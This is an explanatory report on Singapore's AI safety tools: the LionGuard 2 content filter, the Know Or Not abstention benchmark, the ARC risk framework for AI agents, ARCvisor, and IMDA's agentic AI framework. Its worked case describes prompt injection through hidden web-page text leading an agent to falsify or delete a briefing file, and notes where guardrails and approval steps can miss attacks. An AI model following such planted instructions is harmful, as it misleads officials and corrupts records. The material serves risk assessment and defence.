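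An outside team with a competing filter also compared LionGuard 2 with other filters on texts about Southeast Asian cultures (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, *SEA-Guard*, 2026). The team's own model did best, with a PR-AUC of 79.5% on users' prompts, and Google's ShieldGemma was the strongest existing filter, at 75.1%. The test covers Southeast Asia as a whole, while LionGuard 2 was built for Singapore, so the result is weak evidence of how well LionGuard 2 handles Singlish.

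Even a low rate of false alarms could be a nuisance in a government chatbot, where most messages are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a filter wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 495 harmless messages. Even if it also caught all 100 harmful messages, more than four in five of its flags would be mistakes. Developers could raise the filter's cutoff to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more harmful text.

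### The version in use in 2026

The newest public version is LionGuard 2.1. GovTech publishes it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in a collection called *LionGuard 2* that also includes version 2 and a smaller model called 2-lite. All three were last updated in November 2025. Together they have fewer than 200 recent downloads, but that count excludes agencies using LionGuard through Sentinel, GovTech's guardrail service. No public source confirms which version Sentinel runs.

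The main difference between the versions is the embedding model. Version 2 uses one from OpenAI and 2.1 uses one from Google, so developers who run either filter themselves have to send every text to an outside company. If that company changes or withdraws its model, GovTech has to retrain the classifier. GovTech's demonstration page also offers 2-lite, which uses an open Google model that developers can run on their own computers, as they could with the first LionGuard.

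## Tests and risk rules for government chatbots and AI agents

LionGuard can catch abuse, but a government chatbot can also do harm by stating a wrong rule about visas or pensions. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes free software that tests for this failure. Foo shares first authorship with Pradyumna Shyama Prasad of the National University of Singapore.

Many chatbots of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, the system searches the agency's documents for related passages and gives them to the LLM along with the question. This makes invented answers less common, but when the documents lack the answer, the LLM may rely on what it learned in training, which could be out of date or true only in another country. Foo and colleagues want the chatbot to abstain in such cases, by saying that it doesn't know.

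### Removing one fact at a time

Developers usually check this by having an LLM write questions about the documents and asking people to verify that the documents support each answer. Foo and colleagues avoid most of that manual work by deliberately removing the answer. An LLM splits the documents into single facts and writes one question and answer for each. Filters then discard similar entries, so that no remaining entry should reveal the answer to another. Finally, the software removes one entry, asks its question and supplies only the others, a design statisticians call "leave-one-out". The answer is always missing, so the right response is to abstain.

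One sample in the paper uses facts about space exploration. The software removed the entry naming Apollo 17 as the longest Apollo mission, then prompted an LLM to name that mission. The prompt included other entries, such as ones on the first Moon landing and the longest Space Shuttle flight. The LLM answered "Apollo 17", which is correct but counts as a failure because the answer came from its training data instead of the entries provided. Relying on training data is safe enough for the Apollo missions but risky for a pension rule that may have changed last year.

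### Results on Singapore's policies

Foo and colleagues used the software to build PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions from public Singapore sources. It has 135 questions on immigration, 112 on the national pension system, 29 on health insurance and 55 on the driving theory test. They tried it on one LLM, a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

They also varied the instructions. The basic version told the LLM to cite a supplied fact or write "no citation". The strict version told it to use only the supplied text or say "I don't know".

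| Instructions | Entries supplied | Abstained | Answers at least partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8% | 24.0% |
| Basic | All the others | 26.6% | 26.3% |
| Basic | Five most similar | 40.2% | 29.8% |
| Strict | All the others | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| Strict | Five most similar | 60.7% | 33.1% |

A third version presented the facts as somebody's opinions, a technique from earlier research for keeping an LLM close to the text it is given. It did about as well as the basic version.

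Even in the best arrangement, the LLM answered 39% of the questions, although the answer was missing from the entries supplied and it had been told not to use outside knowledge. Two-thirds of those answers were mostly wrong, or about 87 across 331 questions, compared with 247 in the worst arrangement. Strict instructions clearly help, but an agency could not rely on them alone. Supplying all the other entries worked less well than supplying five, perhaps because more loosely related facts give the LLM more material for a plausible answer.

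The comparisons between policy areas are much weaker. Foo and colleagues report that answers on health insurance were right most often, at 50%, and suggest that an LLM that attempts a specialised question probably has knowledge of the subject. But in that setup the LLM answered only eight of the 29 insurance questions, so the 50% represents four correct answers. They gave no margins of error because they considered the software their main contribution.

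The benchmark results also don't show how many answerable questions a chatbot would refuse under the strict instructions, which an agency would want to know before choosing them. A chatbot that refused every question would score 100% for abstention, and Foo and colleagues report no matching test with the fact left in place.

### Can an LLM do the grading?

GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the replies. To check its grading, two team members labelled a sample by hand. GPT-4.1 disagreed with them about whether a reply was an abstention in only 4 of 338 cases.

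Judging accuracy was harder. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels on 86.4% of 206 replies, but a grader that failed every reply would have agreed on 76%, because about three-quarters of them were mostly wrong. GPT-4.1 also failed 12 of the 49 acceptable replies. The team had refined GPT-4.1's grading instructions by comparing its grades with human ones, so agreement on new replies may be lower. The abstention rates in the table are therefore more trustworthy than the accuracy rates.

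A live chatbot has no answer key, so Foo and colleagues also tried Google's Gemini with web search as a fact-checker. When Gemini labelled an answer false, it was right 99% of the time, but it rated 59% of the mostly wrong answers factual. Such a check would let most errors through to citizens, so it is more important that the chatbot abstains in the first place.

### The ARC Framework

Foo, Khoo and Roy Ka-Wei Lee designed the ARC Framework to help organisations find the risks of an AI agent before deploying it. GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* website dates the first version to July 2025, five months before the paper, and credits the digital ministry and the Cyber Security Agency for their feedback. None of the publications separates Lee's contribution from Foo's and Khoo's.

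An assessor using ARC looks at three parts of a system. The components are the LLM, its instructions, its tools and its memory. The design covers how several agents work together, what each may access and how staff monitor them. The capabilities are the actions the system can take by itself, and Khoo and colleagues list 13 of them in three groups:

- cognitive: planning, delegating to other agents, and choosing tools
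- interaction: conversation, handling images and sound, official communication, business transactions, web search, operating a computer's screen, and using other software interfaces
- operational: running code, managing files and data, and managing computer systems

Each part can fail because the agent makes a mistake, an outsider manipulates the agent, or a tool or resource malfunctions. A failure results in one or more of nine hazards. Four concern security: harm to data, applications, networks, or identity and access controls. The other five concern safety: illegal activity, hateful or discriminatory content, other inappropriate content, danger to users, and false information.

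A risk combines a part, a failure and a hazard. For example, an agent that manages data might overload a database with needless queries. Some combinations make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues advise organisations to keep only the risks that research or real incidents support. Their draft register contains 46 risks and 88 technical controls. Level 0 controls are compulsory, organisations may adapt level 1 controls to their own systems, and level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems.

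### Why judge an agent by what it can do?

Khoo and colleagues base their rules on an agent's capabilities rather than its individual tools, because different tools can do the same thing and one tool can do several. Many competing products let an agent search the web, for example, while a single connection to GitHub, a site for storing code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and make its own. New tools also appear so quickly that a list of rules for each one would soon be out of date. Judging by capability also allows lighter treatment for a simple system, since each added capability brings its own risks and controls.

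ARC's capability categories can be too broad. For example, ARC groups reading files with changing them, although an agent that can only read files can't delete them. An assessor has to correct for this when scoring each risk.

### A worked case

Suppose an agency wants an agent that searches the web for news about a policy and updates a shared briefing file. The developers would first declare the agent's capabilities, mainly planning, web search, and managing files and data. They would then look up the risks of each.

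Prompt injection is one risk of web search. A web page can contain hidden text that looks like an instruction. The LLM receives the page and the officer's request together as text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. If it has access to files, it could then insert false claims into the briefing or delete parts of it.

The developers next score the risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. In a similar example, Khoo and colleagues consider a research agent that can search the web but not edit files. They score prompt injection 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because such attacks have succeeded against real systems and the attacker needs no access to the agent. The briefing agent should score at least as high, since it can also change files. The organisation in their example acts on any risk that scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so by that rule the briefing agent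 needs controls against prompt injection.

The register has two compulsory controls for prompt injection. The agent should get its results through a search service that returns them in a fixed format, and a guardrail should screen incoming text for hidden instructions. A level 1 control neutralises special characters in web text before the LLM receives it. To protect the file, the system must keep old versions, and at level 1 a person should approve any destructive change.

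Some risk would remain. Khoo and colleagues warn that a guardrail trained on past attacks may miss a new kind of attack. The agency can restore the file from an old version, but that doesn't help if a minister has already relied on a false briefing. The approval step may not catch a small edit that deletes nothing. Khoo and colleagues also name the interaction of two capabilities as a common source of remaining risk, and here the attack enters through web search and does damage through file access. The register lists each risk under a single capability, so the assessor has to notice the connection. If the agency finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it has to add further measures, such as letting the agent write only to a separate draft that an officer checks.

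### How well does ARC work?

Nobody has shown that ARC reduces harm. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the evidence as two invented examples with "no empirical evaluation yet". A fairly simple experiment could test this by attacking the same agent with and without the recommended controls and comparing how often it fails. Researchers have already built test environments for prompt injection, including AgentDojo, which Khoo and colleagues cite.

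*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing AI agents and classed only one as empirical.

Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers fill in the forms and a central team checks them. The organisation that deploys the agent decides which risks count by setting its own minimum scores, which can change the result considerably. For the research agent, 10 of the 38 applicable risks met both minimums, which led to 17 controls. For a second agent, which writes and launches simple web apps, the minimum for likelihood was 3 instead of 4, and 25 of 48 risks qualified.

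A risk must also meet the minimums for both impact and likelihood to require further action. Under the research agent's rules, a failure rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would need no further action, while one rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood would. An organisation could therefore follow the method correctly and take no further action on a potential catastrophe because it seemed only moderately likely.

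The examples also contain errors. The main text lists ten relevant risks for the research agent, but the detailed assessment marks nine, and only three appear in both places. Two of the ten have numbers that don't exist in the register. The app-building agent is given 48 risks, but the register contains only 46. Khoo and colleagues probably renumbered the register and did not update the examples. These errors don't invalidate the method, but readers can't reproduce the counts.

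ARC's main advantage over its rivals is detail. Khoo and colleagues compare it with three:

- Engin and Hand's "dimensional governance", which tracks an AI system's authority, autonomy and accountability on sliding scales
- a catalogue of threats from OWASP, a software security organisation
- Google's security principles for agents

The ARC paper finds the first hard to put into practice, the second lacking detail on management processes and the third too general. ARC does give developers a specific list of things to build. The paper criticises Engin and Hand for relying on scores and cutoffs that are difficult to set, but ARC needs them too.

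Their complaint that security frameworks depend heavily on human oversight also applies partly to ARC. One compulsory control requires a person to confirm any high-impact or irreversible use of a tool, and several others require human approval.

### ARCvisor and use in government

Filling in an ARC assessment by hand takes time, so the same three authors built a web tool to speed it up. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes the tool, this time with Foo as first author. The user describes an agent or links to its public code. One LLM suggests which capabilities the agent has, and a stronger one scores each risk and gives reasons. The user checks and edits the results, sets the minimum scores, records which controls are in place and exports a report.

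Foo and colleagues tried ARCvisor with governance and engineering staff, who used it on real agents that GovTech was considering deploying. In a survey, the staff rated it 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy on average, and all of them said it cut the time needed by more than half. The paper does not give the number of participants, but Foo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that the tool can't guarantee that it will prevent harm.

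One participant reported that ARCvisor had missed a capability. This matters more than a slightly wrong score because the assessment then leaves out every risk attached to that capability. The user is supposed to catch the mistake, but people tend to accept a form that a computer has already filled in.

The pilot is the best public evidence that anyone in government has used ARC on real systems. GovTech has not said whether its trials of policy and cybersecurity agents used ARC, or how many agencies use the framework.

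### Singapore's national framework for agents

ARC has had a more visible influence on national guidance. On 22 January 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched a governance framework for agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first framework with a comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. Raji and Bashir found no other formal framework devoted to agentic AI.

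The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises organisations on limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. ARC deals mainly with limiting risks in advance and adding technical controls.

IMDA credits ARC as a source for its diagram of an agent's parts, which it also adapted from work by the Cyber Security Agency and the AI company Anthropic. It gives a short sample of technical controls and refers readers to ARC and the Cyber Security Agency's guidance for a fuller list. It also recommends ARC as further reading on both risks and controls.

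The evidence doesn't show that IMDA took its main approach from ARC. Like Khoo and colleagues, IMDA tells organisations to consider the range of actions an agent can take, but it cites the World Economic Forum for that idea. It also covers some questions more fully than ARC does. It separates agents that can only read data from those that can change it, and considers whether an action can be reversed. It warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. Its advice to audit whether human approvals still catch mistakes would also be useful to anyone applying ARC's approval controls.

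The two documents agree on residual risk. IMDA says that some risk will always remain and that each organisation must decide whether it is tolerable.

IMDA updated its framework on 20 May 2026. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), version 1.5 drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving firms such as Google, Tencent and Workday. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the new examples cover agents from outside suppliers, systems of several agents, and automation bias. The update seems to have kept the reference to ARC, since Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, apparently written afterwards, still says the national framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls.
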